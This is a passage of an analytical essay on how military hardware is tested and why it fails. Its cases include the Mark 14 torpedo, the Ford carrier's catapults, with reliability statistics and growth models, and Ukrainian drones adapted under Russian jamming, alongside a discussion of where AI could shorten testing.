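|---|---|---|---|
| Physics left out of the model | Torpedo ran too deep; magnetic exploder worked poorly near the equator | Water flow along the torpedo; magnetic fields around ships at different latitudes | Yes, with some new magnetic measurements |
| Interfaces between parts | Old firing pin in a faster torpedo; heavier warhead | Forces that each part puts on the others, updated after every change | Yes, if it had current data on every part |
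| Variation in manufacture | Warped discs in the exploder's generator | Measured differences between finished copies | Partly, using factory records |
| Human use | Nausea, eyestrain and neck strain | Responses of many different people over hours of wear | Partly; weight is easy to model, nausea much harder |
| Enemy action | Glow from the goggles that could reveal a soldier | Enemy sensors and tactics | The glow, yes; an enemy's choices, only as well as intelligence allows |

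AI would have helped most with the physics and the interfaces, which account for most of the Mark 14's trouble. According to the Naval Submarine League, the theory that explains the depth error was available in the 1930s, though most torpedo designers probably did not know it. An AI system that calculated the flow of water could have found the error in a morning. But a system trained only on Newport's records would have learned to predict the recorder's wrong depths. Correcting them would have required an independent measurement, such as the nets. Known theory is not always enough, as the T-7A's wing rock showed.

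The firing pin shows how a fault can arise when engineers change one part and leave another alone. In the late 1930s, engineers at Newport noticed that friction could stop the pin, and they fitted a stronger spring. When torpedoes later became faster, that spring was no longer strong enough. An AI system could recheck every connected part after each change, which people often skip because it is tedious.

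Manufacturing faults are harder to predict from a design, because the factory may not follow it. Cadmium was scarce during the war, so a plant making the Mark 15, a torpedo for destroyers, plated some of the interior with zinc instead. The zinc corroded, clogged the water strainers and caused engines to fail. A simulation based on the original drawings would have modeled cadmium plating. AI could have warned of the corrosion if someone had recorded the substitution, but records can be incomplete, as with the T-7A's missing supplier data.

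The designers of IVAS could have calculated the weight on a soldier's neck and the width of the view. Predicting how many people would feel sick is much harder, because people differ and because sickness depends on small delays and distortions in the picture. But most of the soldiers who felt unwell did so within three hours, so testing a few dozen volunteers for an afternoon would reveal a problem that common.

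Enemies can exploit or defeat a weapon that works as designed. Engadget's *Microsoft's HoloLens headsets are giving US Army testers nausea* reported concerns that the headset's glow could reveal a soldier's position from far away. A designer can calculate how far away the glow is visible, but only if someone thinks to consider an enemy observer. *Torpedoes* suggests that Japan may have known enough about the magnetic exploder to alter its ships' magnetism, though the evidence is inconclusive. Analysis of a weapon alone could not have predicted that countermeasure, or the jamming that later defeated some weapons in Ukraine.

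### Faults that people could have predicted

Many of these faults were found late because of haste or cost-cutting, which suggests that better analysis could replace some tests. In 1939 a physicist spent about a week at Newport, found four causes of early explosions and reported that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. By October 1941 tests at Newport had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell submarine commanders until the following spring. According to a documentary quoted by Matthews, Albert Einstein, whom the Navy paid $25 a day as a consultant, quickly understood why the contact exploder failed.

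Newport could have used good calculations to move the depth sensor before the first test run, then confirmed the result with a few shots through a net. Calculating the impact forces would have led engineers to the drop test, which doesn't destroy working torpedoes. AI makes such calculations cheap enough that saving money is no longer much of an excuse for skipping them.

The right warning is easy to pick out afterwards, though. An analysis that listed the Mark 14's three faults might also have listed thirty that did not exist, and engineers would have needed tests to find out which were real. Einstein was explaining a failure that crews had already seen. The Bureau rejected holes in a net as evidence, so it would probably not have trusted a calculation that contradicted its own recorder.

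The Army also had warnings about IVAS. In 2022, DOT&E found no improvement in faults that soldiers had reported in earlier trials, including poor vision in low light. The big test mostly confirmed what the Army could already have known, but it also measured how much worse soldiers fought with the goggles than without them, which the Army could not have learned from complaints alone.

William Blandy, who led the Bureau of Ordnance for most of the torpedo crisis, agreed that the faults had been avoidable. He told Newport in 1943 that much of its wartime work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even on a peacetime budget. He called for realistic testing rather than better calculations, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

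## The Ford carrier's catapults and the operating hours that reliability needs

A few realistic shots of the kind Blandy wanted can show that a torpedo does not explode, but it takes far longer to find out how often a machine that usually works will break down. The US Navy has spent more than a decade trying to measure this for two machines on its newest type of aircraft carrier, the Gerald R. Ford.

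Older American carriers launch jets with steam, while the Ford has four electromagnetic catapults, known as EMALS, which pull aircraft along the deck with electric motors. It stops landing aircraft with the Advanced Arresting Gear, in which water turbines and electric motors brake the wire that an aircraft catches with its hook. The Navy wants an average of 4,166 launches between serious catapult failures and 16,500 landings between failures of the arresting gear, but no published test has come close to either figure.

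### The figures from 2013 to 2025

DOT&E publishes a chapter on the ship each year, such as *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* for fiscal 2017. The table gives the average number of launches or landings between failures. The definition of a catapult failure may have changed slightly in 2020, when DOT&E began using a different name for it.

| Period | Catapults (4,166 required) | Arresting gear (16,500 required) | Evidence | DOT&E report |
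|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 240 | 20 | Estimate before sea tests | Fiscal 2013 |
| December 2014 | 340 | – | Estimate before sea tests | Fiscal 2015 |
| April 2016 | 400 | 25 | Estimate before sea tests | Fiscal 2016 |
| June 2017 | 455 | 19 | Estimate before sea tests | Fiscal 2017 |
| 2017–18 | 75 | 76 | First 747 launches and 763 attempted landings at sea | Fiscal 2018 |
| Late 2019 to September 2020 | 181 | 48 | 3,975 launches and landings at sea | Fiscal 2020 |
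| Fiscal 2021 | 460 | 115 | Developmental tests at sea | Fiscal 2023 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 614 | 460 | Developmental tests at sea | Fiscal 2023 |

According to *Ford Reliability* (2022), from the naval blog Navy Matters, DOT&E originally gave a catapult reliability figure of 272 for fiscal 2021, based on 8,157 launches. The later figure of 460 covers 1,758 launches, probably the most recent of the 8,157. The blog's *EMALS and AAG Reliability Data* (2023) quotes DOT&E as saying that catapult reliability appeared to fall again in September 2022, when operational testing began.

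No newer averages are public. The Ford made 8,725 launches and as many landings on a 262-day deployment that ended in January 2024, but DOT&E did not receive enough data to update its figures. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E found catapult reliability consistent with the previous two years, with gradual gains in the cumulative average. The Navy had not scored any arresting-gear data for the operational test since 2022. The operational test should end in fiscal 2027, about ten years after the Navy took delivery of the ship.

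On that deployment the Ford still launched about 33 aircraft a day, which DOT&E reported met commanders' needs. At 614 launches per failure, one of its four catapults would have failed about every 18 days. But the Navy wants the Ford able to launch 160 aircraft a day in wartime. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said this August that the ship had achieved 120% to 130% of the older Nimitz class's rate in a four-day test in February, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, citing USNI News. If he meant the Nimitz's usual 120 a day, the Ford launched 144 to 156.

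The Navy also needs data from live flying to check the computer model it will use to judge the wartime rate. It moved the model to more powerful computers to speed up the checks, but had trouble getting it to run on them.

### What the land tests missed

The Navy built a catapult and arresting gear on land at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and tested them for years before the ship sailed. By July 2017, the catapult had launched weighted sleds 3,801 times and aircraft 523 times. Tests in 2014 showed that launches overstressed F/A-18 fighters carrying fuel tanks under their wings, a serious fault that engineers corrected by changing the control software.

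The tests did not predict well how often the equipment would fail at sea. At the 2017 estimate of 455 launches per failure, the first 747 launches should have produced one or two failures. There were ten, which would happen by chance only about once in 100,000 tries at that rate. The arresting gear, however, at first did four times better at sea than predicted.

Such estimates depend heavily on which failures count. By the end of 2013, the Lakehurst catapult had failed 201 times in 1,967 launches, or about once every ten. The program still estimated 240 launches per critical failure aboard ship, presumably because it excluded minor failures and problems specific to the test site. Definitions also affected the arresting gear's results at sea. DOT&E noted in 2023 that many short failures went unreported in developmental tests, even though they would have prevented a landing.

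Fixing known faults did not make the arresting gear reliable. DOT&E reported that seven separate faults caused the gear's first ten failures at sea, and that the Navy had fixed six of them before the ship's next flights. In the following 3,975 landings the gear failed about 83 times, more often per landing than before. Either the fixes did not work or, more likely, heavier use exposed other faults.

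Some problems came from how the ship's equipment fits together. The four catapults share three groups of energy-storage generators, so the crew can't easily cut power to one catapult for repairs while the others are launching. Spinning down the generators alone takes an hour and a half. On older carriers, crews routinely repair one steam catapult while using another. The Navy identified the weakness in the new design only in fiscal 2015, after nearly all the equipment had reached the shipyard, although a careful review of the drawings could have found it. An AI system that checked how crews would repair each part might have found it years earlier.

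Other failures would have been harder to predict from drawings. In October 2015 the Navy found damage to an electrical unit that was meant to last as long as the ship. DOT&E reported that the unit was so big and heavy that removing it would require cutting a hole in the hull. Later, one failed bank of capacitors disabled all three arresting engines for seven days.

After a transformer failed in the ship's electrical plant, the Navy installed a different design that had worked elsewhere. It did not fully test the new design on land because it wanted to avoid delaying delivery, but flaws in the new arrangement then damaged a main generator and delayed delivery.

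### From an average to a day's flying

If failures come at random and at a constant average rate, the chance of completing n launches without one is

exp(−n/M)

where M is the average number of launches between failures. With M at 455, a day of 160 launches has a 70% chance of passing without a critical failure. A four-day surge at 270 launches a day, or 1,080 in all, has a 9% chance. DOT&E published the same two percentages in its fiscal 2017 report. At the required 4,166, the chances would be 96% and 77%.

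The same formula works for hours of operation, and it shows how long a reliability test must last. Suppose the Navy wants 90% confidence that a machine runs for an average of at least 500 hours between failures. The test must be long enough that a machine with an average of exactly 500 would have only a 10% chance of passing. If the test allows no failures, its length T must satisfy

exp(−T/M) = 0.1, so T = M × ln 10 ≈ 2.3M

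For 500 hours, T is about 1,150 hours. A test that allows one failure has to last about 3.89 times M, or 1,945 hours.

| Failures allowed | Test hours needed | True average that gives an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,150 | 5,160 hours |
| 1 | 1,945 | 2,360 hours |
| 2 | 2,660 | 1,730 hours |
| 5 | 4,640 | 1,190 hours |

A manufacturer therefore needs a machine about ten times better than required to have a good chance of passing the shortest test. Longer tests distinguish better between good and bad machines.

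To demonstrate the arresting gear's 16,500 landings in this way, the Navy would need about 38,000 landings without a failure. MarineLink's *Trump Orders Carriers to Retrofit Aircraft Carriers, Return to Steam Catapults* (2026) reports that the Ford had made 36,863 catapult launches in total by March 2026. It had presumably made about as many landings, so even a perfect arresting gear would not yet have proved it met the requirement. The calculation is the same however the gear was designed, and it applies equally to claims that learned software rarely fails.

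### More machines and harsher tests

Testers can split the hours among several machines. Ten machines running at the same time for 115 hours each provide 1,150 hours in less than five days. This works better for cheap weapons made by the thousand than for a carrier's arresting gear.

However, splitting the test hours among several machines works only if a machine is equally likely to fail in its first hour and its thousandth. Suppose a bearing always wears out after 600 hours. Ten machines could each pass a 115-hour test, and all ten would fail later. To find wear, fatigue or slow corrosion, testers have to run at least some of the machines for as long as they must last in service.

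An accelerated life test shortens that wait by making conditions harsher. Heat speeds up many of the chemical changes that age electronics, and engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation,

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy that sets off the change. For an E of 0.7 electronvolts, a part at 85°C ages about 26 times as fast as one at 40°C, so 385 hours in an oven stand in for 10,000 hours of use. If E is really 0.5, the factor is only about 10, and the same test represents fewer than 4,000 hours.

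Engineers therefore need to know which process will cause the failure. Too much heat can also melt something that would never melt in service, and heating parts in an oven will not reveal a software fault or a crew's mistake. AI could help by modelling the ageing process and choosing the temperatures that best reveal E. In a related method, the highly accelerated life test, engineers increase heat and vibration until something breaks. This finds weak parts within days but does not measure how long they would last in normal use.

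### How reliability grows

A demonstration test treats the design as fixed. During development, engineers change the design as faults appear, and the time between failures rises. This is reliability growth. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the cumulative average (all the hours so far divided by all the failures so far) tended to follow a straight line when he plotted it against test hours on logarithmic scales. In symbols,

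C(T) = C₁ × (T/T₁)^α

where C₁ is the cumulative average after T₁ hours and α is the growth rate. The cumulative average includes early failures that engineers have since fixed, so the current design is better than it suggests. The average for the current design, called the instantaneous average, is

I(T) = C(T)/(1 − α)

Suppose a machine fails twice in its first 100 test hours, a cumulative average of 50, and α is 0.3. The target is an instantaneous average of 500 hours, which requires a cumulative average of 500 × 0.7 = 350. That is seven times the starting value, so

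T = 100 × 7^(1/0.3) ≈ 65,600 hours

One machine would have to run day and night for seven and a half years. If the first design were twice as reliable, with a cumulative average of 100 after the same 100 hours, that average would have to rise only 3.5-fold, and T would be about 6,500 hours.

A first design that is twice as reliable therefore cuts the testing tenfold, which is the best argument for AI-assisted design in these calculations. But even if the first machine off the line already averaged 500 hours between failures, testers would have to run it and its copies for a total of at least 1,150 hours to prove it.

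In the 1970s Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA. It treats failures as random events whose expected rate falls as testing goes on:

rate = λβT^(β−1)

Here β is 1 − α, and λ sets the overall level. In the example, the rate after 100 hours is 0.014 failures an hour, or one every 71 hours, the same as Duane's instantaneous average. Crow's version also lets engineers calculate how uncertain their estimates are. With only two failures in 100 hours, the uncertainty is large. Even if the rate were constant, the 80% confidence range for the average time between failures would run from about 19 to 188 hours. Since doubling the starting value changes the answer tenfold, a forecast of 65,600 hours from so little data is barely more than a guess.

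### Does a better first design really save that much?

The tenfold saving assumes that the growth rate, α, stays the same. It could fall, because a better first design has fewer obvious faults, and those that remain may be rarer and slower to appear. The table shows the hours needed to reach 500 at different growth rates.

| Growth rate (α) | Original first design | First design twice as reliable |
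|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,280,000 hours | 102,000 hours |
| 0.25 | 316,000 hours | 19,800 hours |
| 0.3 | 65,600 hours | 6,500 hours |
| 0.4 | 8,800 hours | 1,560 hours |

If doubling the reliability of the first design also reduced α from 0.3 to 0.25, testing would take 19,800 hours, about a third of the hours the original would need. If α fell to 0.2, the better design would need more testing than the original. But AI could also raise α by diagnosing failures faster and proposing fixes that work the first time. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 would save almost as many hours as doubling the reliability of the first design.

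The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's study for the Pentagon, supports the emphasis on early design. It recommends that developers model the physical causes of failure, such as fatigue and corrosion, before building anything, and criticises a long-used method of adding up standard failure rates for parts. The panel considered growth curves useful for planning and tracking tests, but warned against relying on them for forecasts that no one had checked against real results. Running a machine for longer does not by itself improve it, and fixes vary in how well they work.

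GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) found that the seven weapon programs it reviewed had often put schedule and performance ahead of reliability. AI may therefore be able to improve first designs a good deal, though careful engineers could have made some of the same gains without it.

The Ford's catapults provide a rough check on the growth model. Their cumulative average at sea was 181 after 3,975 launches and 272 after 8,157, counting from the ship's return to sea in late 2019. The growth rate between those points was

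α = ln(272/181)/ln(8,157/3,975) ≈ 0.57

which is unusually fast. Had it continued, the instantaneous average would have passed 1,000 by September 2023, when the ship had made roughly 19,300 launches since its return. Instead, DOT&E found that reliability had not appreciably changed from the earlier figures of 460 and 614, despite upgrades to hardware and software.

This is weak evidence against the model in general, because the growth rate comes from only about 30 failures. A ship on deployment is also a poor place for reliability growth, since the crew has to repair a broken catapult without waiting for a redesign. But the case shows how badly a forecast can go wrong when growth stalls. Even at the faster rate, the catapults would have needed about 230,000 launches to reach 4,166, more than the ship would make in its planned 50-year life at its average pace so far.

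### The case for going back to steam

In August 2026 President Trump ordered the Navy to return to steam catapults on the Doris Miller, the fourth ship of the Ford class. MarineLink reported that the change would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Navy began a study while defending the record of its newer electromagnetic catapults (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Touts EMALS Reliability As It Starts White House Steam Study*). Peck (2026) reported in *Steam catapults?* that by late September the Navy appeared to be keeping the electromagnetic system. In November Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, called a return to steam "a non-starter" (Trevithick, 2026, *Trump's Demand For Steam Catapults On New Carriers Is A "Non-Starter"*).

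Navies have used steam catapults for decades, so engineers have had a huge number of launches in which to find their faults. No designer can quickly match that record. But the Ford's new power plant supplies its catapults with electricity instead of steam, and a steam system adapted to the ship would have new parts and connections without such a record. The Navy would have to start counting failures again on those parts and connections, and would lose much of the benefit of the 36,863 launches it has already made with the electric catapults.

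## Drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine, tested in combat

Ukraine's drones are the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that testing must hold back new weapons. Ukraine's forces used over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. That is more each week than the 36,863 catapult launches the carrier Ford made in almost nine years. Units change the drones constantly and find out within days whether a change worked, because Russian troops are trying to jam the drones or shoot them down.

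### From radio links to fibre-optic cable

A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a camera and a small explosive charge, and its pilot steers it into the target while watching the video. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another sends the video back. Jammers drown out either link by broadcasting on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger.

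Until 2024, Russian jammers in the trenches brought down large numbers of Ukrainian drones by jamming the command link. That spring, Ukrainian programmers distributed MILELRS, a modified version of civilian radio software. It encrypts commands and switches frequency, and soldiers could load it onto receivers they already had. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Halferty Hardy and Remler, 2026), which draws on visits to Ukrainian workshops and front-line units, reports that Russian forces then turned to jamming the video link. The Ukrainians responded with relay drones and with transmitters that hide the video among satellite signals at 10 to 12 gigahertz, but video jamming is still a problem for them.

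In 2024 Russia became the first to fly FPV drones on fibre-optic cable. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) says this has made it harder for Ukraine to defend its supply routes. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, and jammers cannot interrupt the signal inside. The fibre limits how far and how high the drone can fly and how sharply it can turn. By the autumn of 2025 Ukrainian units were also using more of these drones, according to *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (2026) by Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, who met 28 officers, officials and others in Kyiv. The Ukrainians put up nets to catch the Russian drones and searched for the bases of Rubicon, the elite Russian unit that flies many of them.

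Machine vision is another way around jamming. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows that patch of pixels and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link is lost. In autumn 2024 a Ukrainian official said the country was using dozens of such systems, though only on a small part of its fleet (The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*). CSIS's *Closing the Loop* cites drone operators as saying that either side often needs less than a week to find a way of fooling the other's AI models, which can be as simple as putting tyres on the roof of a tank.

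Ukraine has built cheap interceptor drones to bring down Russia's long-range attack drones. Its defence ministry claimed that the interceptors brought down 33,000 drones in March 2026, according to ThePrint, and by then Kyiv was offering its expertise to the United States and the Gulf states (Fortune, 2026). Ukraine also uses Western fighter jets and other modified aircraft to intercept drones (Breaking Defense, *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably*, August 2026).

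### How long a countermove takes

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the think tank CNA, estimated that both sides take two weeks to three months to develop new drones and defences. According to CEPA, the war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle usually takes a few months, and a few weeks at its quickest. Schwennesen and colleagues give an average of six months, but their figure comes from the head of a company that makes naval drones. The founder of TAF Industries, which makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month, says Ukrainian firms improve their products weekly.

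These people are probably counting different things, since a new software version and a new type of drone can both be called an innovation. The table gives a rough division that fits their estimates.

| What changes | Example | What the change requires | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Encrypted command link, target tracking | Loading new code onto existing chips | Days to weeks |
| Radio hardware | Moving video to another frequency band | New transmitters, receivers and antennas | Weeks to months |
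| Airframe | Fibre-optic spool, new type of interceptor | New parts, production and training | Months |

The dates are firmer for JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming was making bombs miss by up to three-quarters of a mile, according to Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The fix, an improved version, arrived in May, about three months after Ukraine began using the kit. Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and hit rates reached their low point in July, about two months after the fix arrived.

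Suppose that a weapon works for a months before the enemy finds an answer, and that the maker then needs f months to fix it. The share of the time in which it works properly is

a/(a + f)

If the enemy takes two months to counter a weapon (a = 2) and the repair takes three (f = 3), the weapon works 40% of the time. If AI cut the repair to one month, that share would rise to 67%. But if AI also sped up the enemy's engineers by the same factor, the share would stay at 40%, however fast both sides became. The formula exaggerates these changes because jamming rarely makes a weapon useless. JDAM's hit rate, for example, was above 60% for much of that year.

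### From the trench to the factory

Many Ukrainian units have workshops at or near the front, where manufacturers' engineers watch their drones fly and change the software on the spot. Operators and technicians also trade fixes in closed chat groups. The founder of the manufacturer Vyriy Drone told CSIS that such feedback can raise accuracy from 10% to 70–80% in one round of upgrades. He was describing his own industry's products, and some of the gain probably comes from crews learning to fly them better.

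The government also rewards units for feedback. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, crews upload videos of their strikes, and a team assisted by AI checks each video and awards points, such as 10 for a tank and 40 for a Russian drone pilot. Units spend the points on new equipment in an online market. Sweijs and colleagues note doubts about whether a count of destroyed targets captures military value. Because the scheme rewards filmed hits, it may also give engineers little information about drones that never took off.

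In March 2026 Ukraine opened a portal that gives allied governments and companies more than two million hours of combat drone video for training AI (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*). A company can use the video to check, without waiting for a test range, whether its software recognises a camouflaged vehicle.

Official approval is quick too. Brave1, a government platform set up in April 2023, supports more than 2,300 manufacturers with money and contacts. Sweijs and colleagues report that Ukrainian companies obtain a NATO Stock Number in two to three months, rather than the typical two to three years. But a stock number is a code in a supply catalogue, so most of the time saved is in paperwork, not testing. Units can order approved weapons directly through the online marketplace DOT-Chain Defence.

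Since July 2025, foreign companies have been able to use the same system through a program called Test in Ukraine. They either hand over a prototype and receive a report on how it performed in battle (Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, 2025) or send engineers to adjust it on site (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Offers Real Battlefield for Foreign Weapon Trials*). The German firm Diehl completed the first trial, of a ground robot (Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*). In August 2025, Brave1's chief executive said that 45 foreign companies had applied and that nobody had to wait months for a permit (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones*). By May 2026, hundreds had applied and dozens were testing (United24 Media's *Ukraine emerges as global battlefield lab for next generation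 drone warfare*). Airbus joined that July (Airbus, 2026).

### Russia's slower start and larger output

Schwennesen and colleagues judge that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but produces far more of whatever works. A Russian developer saw the need for an encrypted command link in 2023, before Ukraine's came into wide use, and built one called Kuznechik. It worked well, and the delay in adopting it came from military buyers rather than from design or testing. They derided it at first and kept ordering drones with ordinary civilian radios.

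Russia has since become better at spreading good ideas. Rubicon trains other drone units, and Russian engineers have extracted the MILELRS software from captured drones for their own use. By August 2025 Russian crews were systematically hunting Ukrainian jammers, radars and drone pilots, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. A pilot with months of experience is harder to replace than a drone, so these attacks also slow Ukraine's learning.

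### Satellite-guided weapons that passed at home

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself with the help of GPS. In early 2014 the US Army fired a new version at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It was 97% reliable, against a requirement of 90%, and half the shells landed within two metres of the aim point. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reported that the shell met its accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming.

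Ukrainian researchers later collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from 55% in January to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. The assessment attributed the decline to Russian jamming, but cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody saw where many of them landed. Ukraine stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped sending it. The Arizona test included jamming, so the most likely explanation is that Russia's jammers were stronger, more numerous or more sophisticated than the ones the Army had set up nine years earlier.

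The Pentagon skipped the operational test for the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB). Boeing and Saab had put an existing glide bomb on an old rocket motor so that troops could fire it from the ground. Bill LaPlante, then head of Pentagon acquisition, said in April 2024 that officials had tested a weapon of this kind only for safety and left the remaining testing to combat. He said it failed because of electromagnetic interference, tactics, training and the difficulties of using it from the ground. He did not name the weapon, but The War Zone's *Have Ground Launched Small Diameter Bombs Been 'Thrown Aside' By Ukraine?* found that only the GLSDB fitted his description.

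When Ukrainian aircraft dropped the same glide bomb, nearly 90% hit their targets, according to The Washington Post. Jamming of the bomb's guidance therefore can't fully explain why the ground-launched version did worse, unless that version flew through much more jamming.

Boeing told Defense One that it was working with the Pentagon on improvements (*Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says*, 2024). A source told Stone that a fix would take months (*Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming*, 2024). The upgraded bomb was ready to ship in March 2025, eleven months after LaPlante's remarks, and testers had fired 19 of them by then (The EurAsian Times). A Ukrainian analyst expected Russia to find a way to counter it within a few months (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Shell shock*, 2025).

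The United States had promised the GLSDB in February 2023, a year before its first reported use. A trial against strong jammers during that year might have exposed the weakness without delaying delivery. LaPlante also said that when a weapon fails soldiers who are fighting for their lives, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside", which limits how much testing can be done in combat.

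### American and German drones at the front

Skydio, a Californian company, sent hundreds of its drones to Ukraine, where they flew off course and were defeated by jamming. Its chief executive conceded that American drones of every class had a poor reputation there, according to Babel's *WSJ*. About 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones that Anduril sent early in the war also struggled. The company replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first, and that a new model delivered in December 2023 had addressed them (Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*).

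Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 because it kept losing its link and missing targets, according to Razom UA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones have destroyed many valuable targets. Troops near Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that another American attack drone, the Switchblade, was inadequate. Its maker, AeroVironment, says in *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) that thousands of its drones work there under the heaviest jamming. Neither company has published hit rates that would show which accounts are right.

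Helsing (2026) reports that the HX-2, the German company's AI-guided attack drone, had hit rates at or near 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. In Ukraine it hit five targets out of 14, or 36%, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. In one unit's trials, only a quarter of the drones took off.

Sources disagree about what caused the reported failures of Helsing's HX-2 drone. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* says the briefing blamed Russian jamming. Militarnyi says most of the problems were in the drone itself, including unstable video and awkward touch controls, and that a faulty catapult caused the failed launches. Helsing disputes the reports of failure, saying that Ukraine approved the HX-2 for the front after successful trials and that the unit that tested it asked for over 1,000 more.

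In May 2026 American and British soldiers flew the HX-2 under jamming in Lithuania and hit 15 of 17 targets (Razom UA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*). Both samples are small. The 95% range for the true hit rate is about 16% to 61% in Ukraine and 66% to 97% in Lithuania. The ranges do not overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Helsing may have improved the drone in the meantime, or the exercise may have been easier than combat.

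DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) includes an eyewitness account of a crew using Helsing's HX-2 drone near Pokrovsk. The motor did not start at first, and clouds then forced the crew to abandon the flight. On a later mission they hit a truck. The unit's sergeant said that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, had also begun badly, but that the company listened to its users and the HF-1 now hits more than half its targets in that area. Helsing said too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a thorough assessment.

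### What makes a test in combat so quick

Testing drones in combat removes most of the wait for a test range. A first-person-view (FPV) drone flight lasts minutes, nobody is on board, and the drone costs a few hundred dollars, so a crew can afford to lose several in a day. Video shows what went wrong until the link fails. Crews also face real enemy jamming, camouflage and surprise, which range staff would have to imitate. Each test-and-fix cycle is so short that Ukrainian developers do not need to reduce the number of cycles.

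Using drones in such large numbers also exposes rare faults. At 200,000 drones a month, a fault that affects one in a thousand will appear six or seven times a day. If a software change raises the hit rate from 40% to 50%, engineers need about 390 flights with each version, or 780 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Ukraine used that many drones in about three hours. At five flights a year, the American rate for hypersonic missiles around the start of 2025, 780 flights would take 156 years. In practice, crews, weather and targets differ, and front-line workshops rarely run such controlled comparisons.

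Small attack drones also escape some tests altogether. They fly once, so nobody needs to know whether the frame will crack after 5,000 hours.

### Lost drones and skipped reviews

One operator told Sweijs and colleagues that the operator's side had lost 15 reconnaissance drones to Russian jamming in a day. Hasty manufacturing has also caused problems for units. About two years before their article, Schwennesen and colleagues heard that 3D-printed parts, which workshops had made because they could not get the originals, often failed, a problem that has since eased. Improvised jammers can bring down friendly drones, and a unit that switches its jammer off to let them pass is exposed to Russian drones.

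Only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range attack drones reach well-defended targets, according to RUSI researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences cause much of the loss, and more testing would not have prevented those losses.

Quality varies between units because a few inventive brigades do much of the experimenting. Soldiers sometimes modify a weapon just before using it, after any legal or safety review has ended or before one has begun. If the weapon then hits the wrong people, it may be unclear whether the designer, the unit's technician or the commander is responsible. Schwennesen and colleagues conclude that speed moves risk from the developer to the soldier.

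Testing a weapon in combat also exposes it to the enemy, as when Russia recovered the MILELRS software. A country at war may accept this risk because it needs the weapon now.

### Why bombers and warheads can't follow

If the Air Force sent its B-21s into battle to find faults, one loss would kill a crew, halve the known test fleet and perhaps let an enemy recover the wreckage. A bomber must also last for decades, so it needs the fatigue tests that a drone can skip. Engineers can't rely on combat use to find faults in a nuclear warhead, because the first failure might be decisive.

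Parts of expensive weapons can still be tested in combat. A company could fly a missile's satellite receiver or target-recognition software on a cheap drone over the front, much as Northrop flew the bomber's electronics on another aircraft. It would learn how well they work under real jamming, but nothing about heat at Mach 10 or how a bomb leaves its bay.

Schwennesen and colleagues think other countries can copy the short path between users and engineers, but not the threat to national survival that makes Ukrainians accept the risks. Geography also limits how far Ukraine's lessons apply. Ukrainian troops told CSIS that American drones recently tested in the United States were soon lost over the forests near Kharkiv because their cameras could not distinguish features in the unbroken green. Software trained on those forests may do no better over the Pacific.

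### Three months to a demonstration

The United States has begun to copy parts of this in peacetime. Its Army tests new systems with allies in the Flytrap exercises, including the one in Lithuania where the HX-2 flew (Grosswald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*). American start-ups have also partnered with Ukrainian drone makers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US learns from Ukraine to build high-quality drones*. But a former Pentagon official told CSIS that drone companies struggle to get onto American ranges, especially to test against jamming, and can wait months for another try.

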